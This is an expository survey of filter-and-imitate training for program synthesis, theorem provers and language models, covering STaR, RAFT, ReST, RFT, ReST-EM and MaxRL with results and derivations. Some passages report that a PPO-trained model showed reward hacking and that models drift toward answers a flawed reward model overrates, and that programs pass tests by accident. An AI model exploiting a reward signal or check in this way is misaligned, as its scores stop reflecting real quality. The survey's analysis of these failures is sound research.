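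*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to write programs in BF, a language with eight commands. The system keeps a list, called a priority queue, of the ten best distinct programs it has found so far. The queue starts empty, and the network's initial weights are random. After each small update to the network, the system samples new programs, adds any that make the top ten, and trains the network to make the listed programs more probable.

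The queue resembles the elite of the cross-entropy method, as Abolafia and colleagues point out, but it keeps its best programs from one round to the next. Suppose a system samples five programs per round and imitates two. The scores are 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 in the first round and 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 in the second. With an elite fraction of 0.4, the system imitates the programs that scored 8 and 6, then those that scored 7 and 5. With a queue of two, whose threshold can never fall, it imitates the programs that scored 8 and 6, then those that scored 8 and 7.

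The queue also becomes more selective as the search goes on. Each run could try up to 20 million programs, divided among 32 copies of the network, each with its own queue. By the end of a full run, a queue would hold the best 10 of about 625,000 programs, or 0.0016%, far less than the usual elite fraction. A filter this strict could easily cause premature convergence, but two features work against it. The queue rejects duplicates, so one program can't fill it, and the training objective includes a bonus for varied output, which plays a similar role to the added noise in Tetris.

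A permanent queue works best when scores are exact. A program that scores well by luck stays in the queue until ten others score higher, whereas the cross-entropy method discards it after one round. This may help explain why Abolafia and colleagues found solutions to the list-reversal task only when they used the same test cases throughout.

They ran each method 25 times on each of 26 tasks. The table gives the average number of runs per task that found a program that passed the training tests, and the number whose program also passed a large set of held-out tests.

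| Method | Passed training tests | Also passed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient (REINFORCE) | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Priority queue training | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Priority queue and policy gradient together | 12.9 | 5.4 |

Adding the policy gradient, which had helped Liang and colleagues, made no difference. Abolafia and colleagues were surprised that the queue worked by itself. They suggested that the method acts as a simple hill climber, with the queue saving progress and the network exploring nearby. Since the queue holds programs from older versions of the network, the method is a borderline case of filter-and-imitate training, like self-imitation learning.

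### Language models that prove theorems

Proof assistants such as Metamath and Lean are programs that check formal proofs. A proof starts with a goal, the statement to prove, and each step either proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a language model, GPT-f, to propose steps in Metamath. Its search samples 32 steps for a goal, discards the invalid ones, and continues from the new goals.

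They then ran two rounds of the loop. In each, the model searched for proofs of the training theorems, and they retrained it on the human proofs and the ones it had found. In a second version, the model also learned to predict whether a goal was provable, from the goals it had proved and those it had not. This prediction guided the search as a value function.

The larger of two models barely improved by imitating its own proofs, but adding the value function raised its proof rate by almost five percentage points. Most of its gain therefore depended on learning from failures, which a plain filter discards. The smaller model improved from 34.8% to 38.3% with imitation alone.

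Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied the loop to Lean. They note that a game-playing program always faces an opponent of its own strength, but a prover that meets a theorem far beyond its ability has no easier version to practise on. They therefore gave the model many statements of varied difficulty, mostly without requiring proofs, so that each round could bring slightly harder ones within reach. Each round had three steps:

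1. Search for proofs of all the statements, guided by a prediction of how long the remaining proof will be.
2. Collect the successful searches from this round and all earlier ones, and remove duplicate steps.
3. Fine-tune the original model on these steps and the human proofs.

The table gives proof rates before and after iteration. Mathlib is Lean's main library, and miniF2F is a set of competition and textbook problems.

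| Training | Test | Rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, imitation only | Metamath | 2 | 42.6% | 43.2% |
| GPT-f, with value function | Metamath | 2 | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| Lean, mathlib statements | Mathlib, one attempt | 8 | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| Lean, full set of statements | miniF2F, one attempt | 8 | 25.9% | 29.6% |
| Lean, full set of statements | miniF2F, 64 attempts | 8 | 33.6% | 36.6% |

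The Lean figures exclude an initial round of sampling and retraining, which raised the mathlib rate from 46.7% to 56.3% by adding the length prediction and the model's first proofs. Over the next eight rounds on mathlib, the share of training statements the model could prove rose from 68% to 76%, and the average length of the proofs it found for them fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0.

Polu and colleagues tested whether the loop's gains came only from making many attempts. They compared it with a version that kept sampling but never retrained. Retraining solved more problems, even after they adjusted for the extra computation it required. The difference was clearest on artificial inequalities with seven levels of difficulty, where the loop with retraining proved six problems at the hardest level and sampling alone proved none.

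Polu and Sutskever had compared their process to the expert iteration of Anthony and colleagues. The 2022 paper credits expert iteration to DeepMind's AlphaZero paper instead.

### Provers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the loop to improve provers. *FormalML* (2025) ran one round on two existing provers, with eight attempts at each of about 88,000 problems, and reported that their first-attempt success improved by 20%. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) trained a small open prover on successful proofs that the prover itself had found with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The prover solves 50.8% of miniF2F problems within 16 attempts.

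Large language models have since done much better. Kripner and Straka list scores on miniF2F of 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which both reason in text and were refined with reinforcement learning. In April 2026, *Compile to Compress* reported that the best specialised prover with about 32 billion parameters solved 110 of 660 problems on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition. By September, five systems had reportedly solved all 672 problems in the current version, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

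The strongest results no longer require a model trained specially for proofs. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models tools for using Lean and let them revise a proof until the checker accepted it or the budget ran out. With this method, GPT-5.5 solved 670 PutnamBench problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5.6 Sol also settled eight problems listed as open, but it proved only 14 of 23 theorems in a set at the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

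h1 has a filter but no imitation step. The model uses the checker's error messages to correct the current proof, and its parameters never change. A capable enough model can therefore do very well without retraining on its own proofs, although its developers may have used similar training to build it.

### Starting with no successes

If no sample passes the filter, the loop has nothing to imitate, a problem called a cold start. Dechter and colleagues showed that learning depends heavily on easy tasks. Removing either the constant functions or the linear ones alone from their polynomials made no difference, but removing both sharply reduced performance. When they kept only quadratics whose coefficients were all greater than 1, the first round solved nothing and learning never began.

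One remedy is a curriculum that presents easy tasks before hard ones or mixes the two. Polu and colleagues wrote proofs for 100 easy inequalities, then let the loop progress to harder ones. Liang and colleagues restricted the programs rather than the questions, first allowing only short programs with one kind of operation, then longer ones built from relations that had already proved useful. This raised the average F1 of the best programs found from 78.5 to 89.5. Their interpreter also blocked invalid choices, which cut the options at each step from 23,000 to fewer than 100.

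Another remedy is partial credit. Abolafia and colleagues scored a program by how close its output was to the correct output, because a pass-or-fail reward was too sparse to learn from in practice. Provers more often start by imitating human proofs. Kripner and Straka's prover needs this stage because it is hard to get even valid and varied steps from an untrained network.

A system can also relabel a failed program with the task it does solve. For example, a program that was meant to sort a list but reverses it is a correct solution to the task of reversing a list. Reward-conditioned policies reuse poor attempts on the same principle.

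DreamCoder's invented tasks are close to this idea. The system samples a random program from its library, runs it, and treats the result as a new task, which is certain to have a solution. It then searches for the most probable program that solves the task and trains the network on that program instead of the sampled one, so the network learns one simple solution rather than many equivalent ones. The system can generate unlimited tasks this way, which helps when there are only 100 to 200 real ones. Early on, however, the random programs are too simple for the network to learn much from them.

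### Passing for the wrong reason

A program can pass its tests by accident. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question about where someone died. If the person was born in the same place, a program that looks up the birthplace gets full reward. Under their storage rule, the correct program cannot replace it later, because both have the same length and reward. Other questions partly correct this, since looking up the birthplace fails for people who died elsewhere, and the network uses the same parameters for every question.

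In the BF experiments, more than half of the apparent successes were of this kind. On the task of shifting a list to the left, priority queue training passed the training tests in all 25 runs and the held-out tests in none. Rewarding shorter programs did not remove the problem. One of the shortened programs worked only for inputs of up to six numbers, the length of the longest input in its tests. Adding more tests to the filter would catch more false successes, but it could also make the first success harder to find.

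Formal proofs are safer, because a checker examines every step instead of a few examples. But the checker only verifies the statement as written, which may not be the one the author meant. Moalla and colleagues found several such errors when their system produced suspiciously short disproofs. In one case, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a necessary assumption. The disproof was valid, so imitating it would do less harm than imitating a program that passed its tests by luck, but it did not settle the actual conjecture.

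The software around the checker can also have bugs. Kripner and Straka discovered that a standard interface to Lean accepted some invalid proofs. They fixed the bug and rechecked every proof their system found as a separate Lean file. During training, repeated imitation would amplify the effects of such a bug, just as it amplifies errors in a robot planner's learned model.

### Easy problems crowding out hard ones

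Suppose a system attempts two problems 100 times each, solving one 90 times and the other once. If it keeps every success, 90 of its 91 training examples come from the problem it already usually solves. Liang and colleagues avoid this by keeping one program per question, and DreamCoder keeps at most five per task.

Polu and colleagues found that removing duplicates across all rounds was important for keeping the loop stable. With duplicates removed, the model no longer fits its own success-conditioned distribution. In the earlier example of a policy with two correct answers, A was four times as common as B among the successes, but without duplicates the two count equally once the system has found both. Because the system stores successes from every round, B also stays in the training data even if later batches miss it, so a rare solution is much less likely to disappear by chance.

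Kripner and Straka balance the attempts as well as the examples. After a set number of attempts at each theorem, their system makes fewer at those it has proved several times in a row and at those it has never proved. It also spends less time on theorems with a known one-step proof, since no shorter proof exists. The system then spends most of its computing time on theorems it can prove only sometimes.

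## Language models trained on their own best answers

A computer can test a program or check a formal proof, but it can't check most ordinary text in the same way. Self-training, an older method in language processing, relies on the model's own confidence instead. The model labels unlabelled examples, then trains on the labels it was most confident in as if a person had supplied them. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) traces self-training to a 1965 paper on pattern-recognition machines. It lists David Yarowsky's 1995 work on word-sense disambiguation, which is deciding what a word such as "bank" means in a given sentence, among the method's later uses.

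Self-training has the same four steps as filter-and-imitate training, but the score comes from the model itself. If the model assigns high confidence to the financial meaning of "bank" in a sentence about a river, the filter keeps the mistake and the imitation step reinforces it. The methods below take their scores from outside the model, using either an answer key or a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

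### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection is the filter-and-imitate loop without the imitation step. The model writes $n$ answers, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Lambert's chapter *Rejection Sampling*, in the textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, counts WebGPT among the influential systems that used it. WebGPT, which OpenAI described in 2021, answered questions using a web browser. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) cites WebGPT as evidence that best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning.

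The drawback is that the model must generate $n$ answers to every question, and the returns diminish. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8 answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77, and the best of 32 is 2.07. Training the model on the selected answers moves this extra computation from use to training. In a translation experiment by Gulcehre and colleagues, the best model trained this way needed fewer than 10 samples to match what the original model achieved with 200.

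The target of such training has a simple form. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers to a prompt that score below answer $y$. If no two answers tie, the best of $n$ follows the distribution

$$q(y) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y).$$

With $n = 8$, exact imitation would make the best answer eight times as probable and a median answer one sixteenth as probable. The weight depends only on an answer's rank, so unlike exponential weights, it stays the same if every reward is multiplied by ten.

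A designer must also decide whether to keep the best answers to each prompt or the best answers overall. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five training examples with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall replaces the 0.6 answer with a second answer to the third prompt, one that scored 0.7. This raises the average score but leaves the fifth prompt out of training.

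### STaR and the second attempt with a hint

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the loop to teach a language model to reason in words. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only a handful of worked solutions. They put about ten of these solutions in the prompt of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For each training question, the model wrote out its reasoning, called a rationale, and an answer. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the resulting model for the next round.

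STaR takes only one answer per question, close to the model's most probable answer. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more data, the models got worse, because more of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning.

A question the model gets wrong would normally add nothing to the training data, so STaR gives the model a second attempt with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new rationale ends in that answer, STaR adds the rationale to the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the question unaided.

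Let $z$ be a rationale, $x$ the question and $y^*$ the correct answer. The success-conditioned distribution over rationales is

$$\pi^{+}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z)}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}.$$

Sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones draws exactly from the model's own distribution conditioned on a correct answer, but if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each example takes about a thousand samples. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint usually produces an example in one attempt. However, the model may then justify the answer with reasoning it would never have produced without the hint, so the rationale comes from a different distribution. STaR with hints is therefore a borderline case of filter-and-imitate training.

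On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger trained on the answers alone. Hints made little difference on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, where STaR scored 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them, compared with 5.8% for training on the answers alone. One likely reason is that hints produced usable rationales for another 8.5% of the training questions on CommonsenseQA but only 0.5% on GSM8K.

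Hints had the clearest effect on addition. GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums, and one round with hints raised this to 32%. Without hints, the model learned in stages, making little progress on longer numbers until it could add shorter ones.

The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can pass, and a random guess on a five-choice question is right a fifth of the time. Even so, the reasoning seems to have improved. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the rationales. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. The method needs a model that can already reason a little. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic.

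Later researchers disagree about hints. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary tests that hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (2026), Lee, Kveton and colleagues found that using hints for every question worked better than full STaR or plain filtering. They trained five models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the scores people had given to chatbot answers and summaries. For one model they describe in detail, the hints-only version was more accurate than STaR despite training on fewer examples.

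Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Knowing that a person gave a summary 2 out of 7 suggests what to look for in it, while knowing that the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 42 gives little help in solving it. Lee and colleagues chose their tasks for this reason. They also allowed plain filtering only one attempt per question, so their results do not show how hints compare with a filter that can choose among many attempts.

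### Training on the highest-scoring answers

Chat answers and translations have no answer key, so RAFT, Llama 2 and ReST all rely on learned scores. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the simplest of the three. In each round, Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts, sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers to each, kept the highest-scoring one, and fine-tuned the current model on the answers they kept. They tested RAFT on a 7-billion-parameter model, using conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 answers per prompt, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. The reward stopped improving after 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 answers per prompt, and after 15 to 18 rounds with 8.

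Dong and colleagues also trained one model on another's answers. A smaller model's score improved from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own best answers, and to 0.74 when it trained on those of the 7-billion-parameter model. The second result came from ordinary imitation of a better teacher, as with the smaller Llama 2 models.

Meta developed its Llama 2 chat models through five successive internal versions, collecting new human preference data along the way. According to *Llama 2*, the team used only rejection sampling (choosing the best of several answers and fine-tuning on it) until the fourth version. After that, it then trained the rejection-sampled model with PPO, a policy-gradient method. Each version started again from the base model. The team also had to keep adjusting how randomly it sampled, because the setting that produced the best top answer changed during training.

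Before any use of PPO, Meta's own reward models already scored the third version above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. These scores may have been biased in its favour, because it was trained to score well on those reward models. Human evaluators compared the finished 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on helpfulness, and it won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%.

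ReST (reinforced self-training) reduces sampling by using each batch several times. Gulcehre and colleagues applied it to machine translation. A "Grow" step samples many translations of each sentence and adds them to the human ones. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the examples in this batch that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cross-entropy method also raises its threshold, but it draws new samples each time. Higher thresholds leave less data, so each Improve step continues from the previous model with a lower learning rate to avoid overfitting.

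On a German-to-English test, the average reward was 70.9 out of 100 after training on human translations. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a version with two Grow steps reached 83.1. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried more complicated reinforcement-learning losses in the Improve step, but plain imitation gave the highest reward.

Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the original model, but their ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. They gave the highest ratings after one Grow step, although the reward kept rising with more Grow steps. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on.

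### Training on correct solutions

Mathematics problems with known answers allow a stricter filter. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, for a single round of the loop on GSM8K. They fine-tuned a model on human solutions, then used it to generate 100 solutions to each training question. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one example of each distinct list of equations. They then added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original model on the combined set.

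The table shows their results for three sizes of the first LLaMA model.

| | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on human solutions | 35.9% | 43.0% | 54.6% |
| Accuracy after RFT | 41.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Correct solutions per question, out of 100 | 53.3 | 62.5 | 88.7 |
| Distinct correct solutions per question | 5.25 | 5.26 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve it. It had overfitted to the training questions and kept writing the same few solutions. For the smaller models too, the number of distinct solutions mattered more than the total. Training with all the duplicates gave similar accuracy and took much longer. When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3% accuracy, almost eight points more than when it trained only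 on its own.

Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed ReST-EM, which repeats the loop on harder problems. They derived it from Dayan and Hinton's use of expectation-maximisation, hence the name. With a binary reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same samples, so ReST-EM drops the rising thresholds of ReST. It also leaves out the human solutions.

Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on introductory programming tasks from APPS. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming task. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

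Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The gains did not last for many rounds:

- On APPS, they stopped after the first round, and the second made the models worse on new tasks.
- On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model still improved slightly, to 41.0% in the second round and 41.9% in the third.

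Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the models were probably overfitting. This may have happened sooner on APPS because it has only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. Repeating the process still helped somewhat. When Singh and colleagues replaced the three rounds on MATH with a single round on three times as many samples, the largest model reached only 40.3%.

Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's own solutions with training on human ones, using one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so questions. The model learned more from its own solutions, which they suggest are closer to what it would naturally write. But a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the largest model's solutions than from its own, probably because the largest model had solved more of the questions.

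RFT helped larger models less than smaller ones, while ReST-EM helped them slightly more. Much of this difference is probably due to the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, the 33-billion-parameter model already answered the training questions correctly 89% of the time, which left little for a filter to select. The models on MATH still failed most of the new problems. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the same questions before sampling, which reduced the variety of the solutions, whereas Singh and colleagues started from a model that had not trained on the human solutions.

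### The small differences

The table compares the versions, including the rejection-sampling stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. "Original" means each round of training starts from the same early model, and "latest" means it continues from the newest one.

| Method | Samples | Filter | Score | Training starts from | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One per question, then one with a hint | Correct answer | Binary | Original | Many |
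| RAFT | 8 to 32 per prompt | Best per prompt | Learned | Latest | 10 to 18 |
| Llama 2 | Several per prompt | Best per prompt | Learned | Original | Several |
| RFT | 100 per question | Correct and distinct | Binary | Original | One |
| ReST | Many per sentence | Above a rising threshold | Learned | Latest | One or two |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 per problem | Correct, at most ten | Binary | Original | Up to three |
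| DeepSeek-R1 | Several per prompt | Correct and readable | Mixed | Original | One |

Singh and colleagues compared training from the original model with continuing from the latest one on programming tasks. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but the models that started from the original did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Continuing from the latest model apparently made the models more specialized to the training tasks. Havrilla and colleagues also found that going back to the original model was crucial for the best performance in their version of expert iteration.

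By contrast, the task mostly determines whether the score is binary or learned, but the choice affects how long the loop can safely run. A model can overfit to a small set of questions under either kind of score. With a learned score, it can also drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, as happened with ReST.

### Comparisons with PPO

Much of these methods' appeal in 2023 was that they were easier to run than PPO, the obvious alternative. PPO normally keeps four networks in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a network that predicts future reward. RAFT separates sampling, scoring and training, so it needs only one network in memory at a time.

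In experiments by Dong and colleagues, RAFT reached an average reward of 2.29, against 2.08 for the version of PPO they chose as the main comparison. Human judges compared the two on 100 prompts and preferred RAFT on 66 and PPO on 14. Against another version of PPO, with a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, RAFT led by only 44 to 32. RAFT was also faster, taking 5 to 7 hours compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run. But PPO ran short of memory, so the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters with it, while they trained the whole model with RAFT. They also left PPO's sampling settings at their defaults.

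Gulcehre and colleagues found a larger gap. PPO reached a reward of 71.6 on the German-to-English test, compared with 77.8 for ReST with one Grow step and a similar amount of data. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points while ReST's did not change, a sign that PPO was reward hacking.

Havrilla and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using mathematics problems with reliable answer keys. Their version of expert iteration is the filtering loop without tree search. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of math word problems, for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. PPO here uses a reward only for the final answer.

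| Test and starting point | Size | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trained on human solutions | 7 billion | 41% | 48% | 44% |
| GSM8K, trained on human solutions | 13 billion | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 7 billion | 5% | 31% | 32% |
| GSM8K, no human solutions | 13 billion | 3% | 40% | 41% |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 7 billion | 6% | 58% | 44% |
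| SVAMP, no human solutions | 13 billion | 5% | 69% | 51% |

Havrilla and colleagues had expected PPO to need far fewer samples, as it often does when a network learns from scratch. At first this seemed true. Starting from models trained on human solutions, PPO reached its best accuracy on GSM8K after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. But PPO's memory requirements slowed it down, so both methods took about a day.

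Much of the difference came from how many answers expert iteration drew per question. With 96 answers to each of about 7,500 questions, each round uses more than 700,000 samples. When Havrilla and colleagues started from models that had not been trained on human solutions and drew only 4 answers per question, or about 30,000 samples per round, expert iteration needed more rounds but no more samples in total than PPO. Its final accuracy was a few percentage points lower. They took the similar efficiency as further evidence that neither method explores much.

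Havrilla and colleagues do not expect the result to carry over to learned rewards. Earlier studies had found PPO better at satisfying human preferences, and they suggest that PPO's penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it from exploiting a flawed reward model. In the ReST experiments, however, it was the PPO model that showed signs of reward hacking. All these comparisons used models that are small by current standards, and none establishes how either method performs against newer methods such as GRPO.

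### Uses in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, filtering and imitating had become one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert notes that it can come after the first fine-tuning on instructions, after reinforcement learning from human preferences, or after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

Filter-and-imitate training serves as a warm start for reinforcement learning, because a round of imitation that raises the pass rate gives reinforcement learning more successes to work with. Llama 2 was trained in this order, with PPO starting from a model fine-tuned by rejection sampling. The filtered answers can also provide general training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt from its best current model and used a reward model to select one for fine-tuning.

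DeepSeek-R1 also used the loop between two stages of reinforcement learning. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes this kind of recipe. Once the first stage has stabilised, the developers sample many answers and keep the correct, clear ones. They mix these with other material to make a dataset of about 800,000 examples and fine-tune on it. Fine-tuning on the best answers of a model that has become very good at mathematics can pass on its reasoning, while the other material adds broader abilities.

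The name RFT is also used for training a model on another model's answers. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) calls RFT widely used for mathematical reasoning, but describes a version in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the solutions and the student's own attempts are not used.

Other researchers have changed how rejected or selected samples are used. *Re-ReST* (2024) trains language agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions such as searches. When an attempt fails, a second model revises it using feedback from the task, and the corrected version can be added to the training data. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to choose promising beginnings of solutions. The model writes new endings for them and learns from these endings with GRPO, so it uses the selected text as a starting point and never imitates it. This method did better than ordinary GRPO on programming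 tests.

The plain loop remains a common baseline for newer methods, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues. But Lambert complains that it is widely used and poorly documented. Published accounts often leave out which prompts the developers used, how they chose the reward model and where the stage came in the training sequence. This makes comparisons hard to interpret, because two baselines with the same name may differ in ways that affect the result, such as whether training restarts from the original model.

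Lambert's companion code trains one model on the answers with the highest rewards and, as a control, another on the same number of answers chosen at random. If the two perform equally well, the reward model is not providing a useful signal, and any improvement must come from the extra fine-tuning.

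## How far the methods are mathematically the same

On mathematics problems, Havrilla and colleagues found little difference between filtering and a policy-gradient method. A mathematical reason to expect this is that, with binary rewards and fresh samples, copying the correct answers to a question changes the model in the same direction as following the policy gradient. The two methods differ when the model trains on many questions at once, reuses old samples or learns from small batches.

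### The gradient of log success

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. The imitation step follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ for each correct answer $y$. To see how this affects the pass rate $p$, take the gradient of its logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{p} = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \frac{\pi(y)}{p}\,\nabla \log \pi(y).$$

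The last step uses the rule $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. The factor $\pi(y)/p$ is the success-conditioned distribution $\pi^{+}(y)$, so the right-hand side is the average imitation gradient over the model's correct answers. A small imitation step is therefore a gradient ascent step on the logarithm of the pass rate.

Multiplying both sides by $p$ gives $\nabla p$, the direction that REINFORCE follows. For a single question, the two methods therefore differ only in step size, which is Russo's result.

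The identity holds at the policy that produced the samples. After training changes the policy, the old samples may no longer match the new policy's success-conditioned distribution, and if a method keeps using them, its updates start to differ from the policy gradient.

### How much each question counts

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so improving its answers to one can make its answers to another worse. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods resolve this conflict differently. Each method performs gradient ascent on the average of $h(p)$ over all questions, where $p$ is a question's pass rate and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the method. Each question is weighted by the slope of $h$ at its pass rate.

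| Method | Function $h(p)$ | Weight at $p = 0.1$ | Weight at $p = 0.8$ | Weight at $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO (approximately) | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.33 | 2.5 | 10.05 |
| Rejection sampling (approximately) | $\log p$ | 10 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can offset the overall size. With rejection sampling, a gain of one percentage point on the question with pass rate 0.1 counts as much as a gain of eight points on the question with pass rate 0.8. The same one-point gain counts as much as 1.33 points with GRPO and one point with REINFORCE. GRPO also gives heavy weight to questions the model almost always gets right, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when the pass rate is near 0 or 1.

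The figures for rejection sampling apply when the method averages over each question's correct answers before combining the questions. If it pools all the correct answers instead, the easier question contributes eight times as many examples. This cancels the eightfold difference in weight, so the first training step follows REINFORCE's objective. Two methods called RFT can therefore have different objectives, depending on whether they limit the number of examples per question.

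Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the pass rate. Every increasing $h$ has the same maximum when there is only one question, or when there are many and the model is flexible enough to answer all of them correctly. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies from task to task.

### The case for the logarithm

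*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* makes the opposite case. When a network learns to label images, training normally maximises the log-probability of the correct label. Tajwar and colleagues argue that training on right and wrong answers should do the same, and that reinforcement learning only approximates it. Let pass@$k$ be the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Then

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \left[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\right]\nabla p.$$

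REINFORCE keeps only the first term. At a pass rate of 0.1, the series in brackets is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to the weight of 10 in the table. At 0.8, it is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, which adds up to 1.25.

Their method, MaxRL, draws $N$ samples per question and averages the imitation gradient over the correct ones, making no update if none are correct. The expected update is exactly the first $N$ terms of the series. With one sample, it is REINFORCE. For the question with pass rate 0.1, the weight rises to 3.44 with four samples and 8.15 with sixteen. More samples therefore change the objective in MaxRL, while in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. This basic update is the same as the rejection sampling that Davis and Recht analysed.

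The practical version also gives wrong answers a negative weight. Suppose 2 of 16 answers are correct, so the average reward is 0.125. Subtracting the average from each reward gives 0.875 for a correct answer and −0.125 for a wrong one. REINFORCE with this adjustment uses these values as weights. GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and −0.38. MaxRL divides them by the average reward, which gives 7 and −1.

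GRPO's negative weights put it outside filter-and-imitate training as defined here, but with fresh samples and exact averages, pushing wrong answers down has the same effect as pulling correct ones up. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over all the model's samples is zero. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward therefore doesn't change the expected update.

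Tajwar and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO when the model had one attempt. When a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer from many attempts, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. The choice of $h$ therefore affected how well real models performed, although it makes no difference to an ideal model.

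### One rule for all of training

Song and colleagues extend this result to the whole training process. Developers usually train a language model first on general text, then on more selective text and worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. The early stages already maximise likelihood, and MaxRL maximises the likelihood of the model's own correct answers, so every stage can use the same loss with different data. In this framework, MaxRL and REINFORCE imitate the same distribution of answers to each question. They differ only in that REINFORCE weights each question in proportion to its pass rate.

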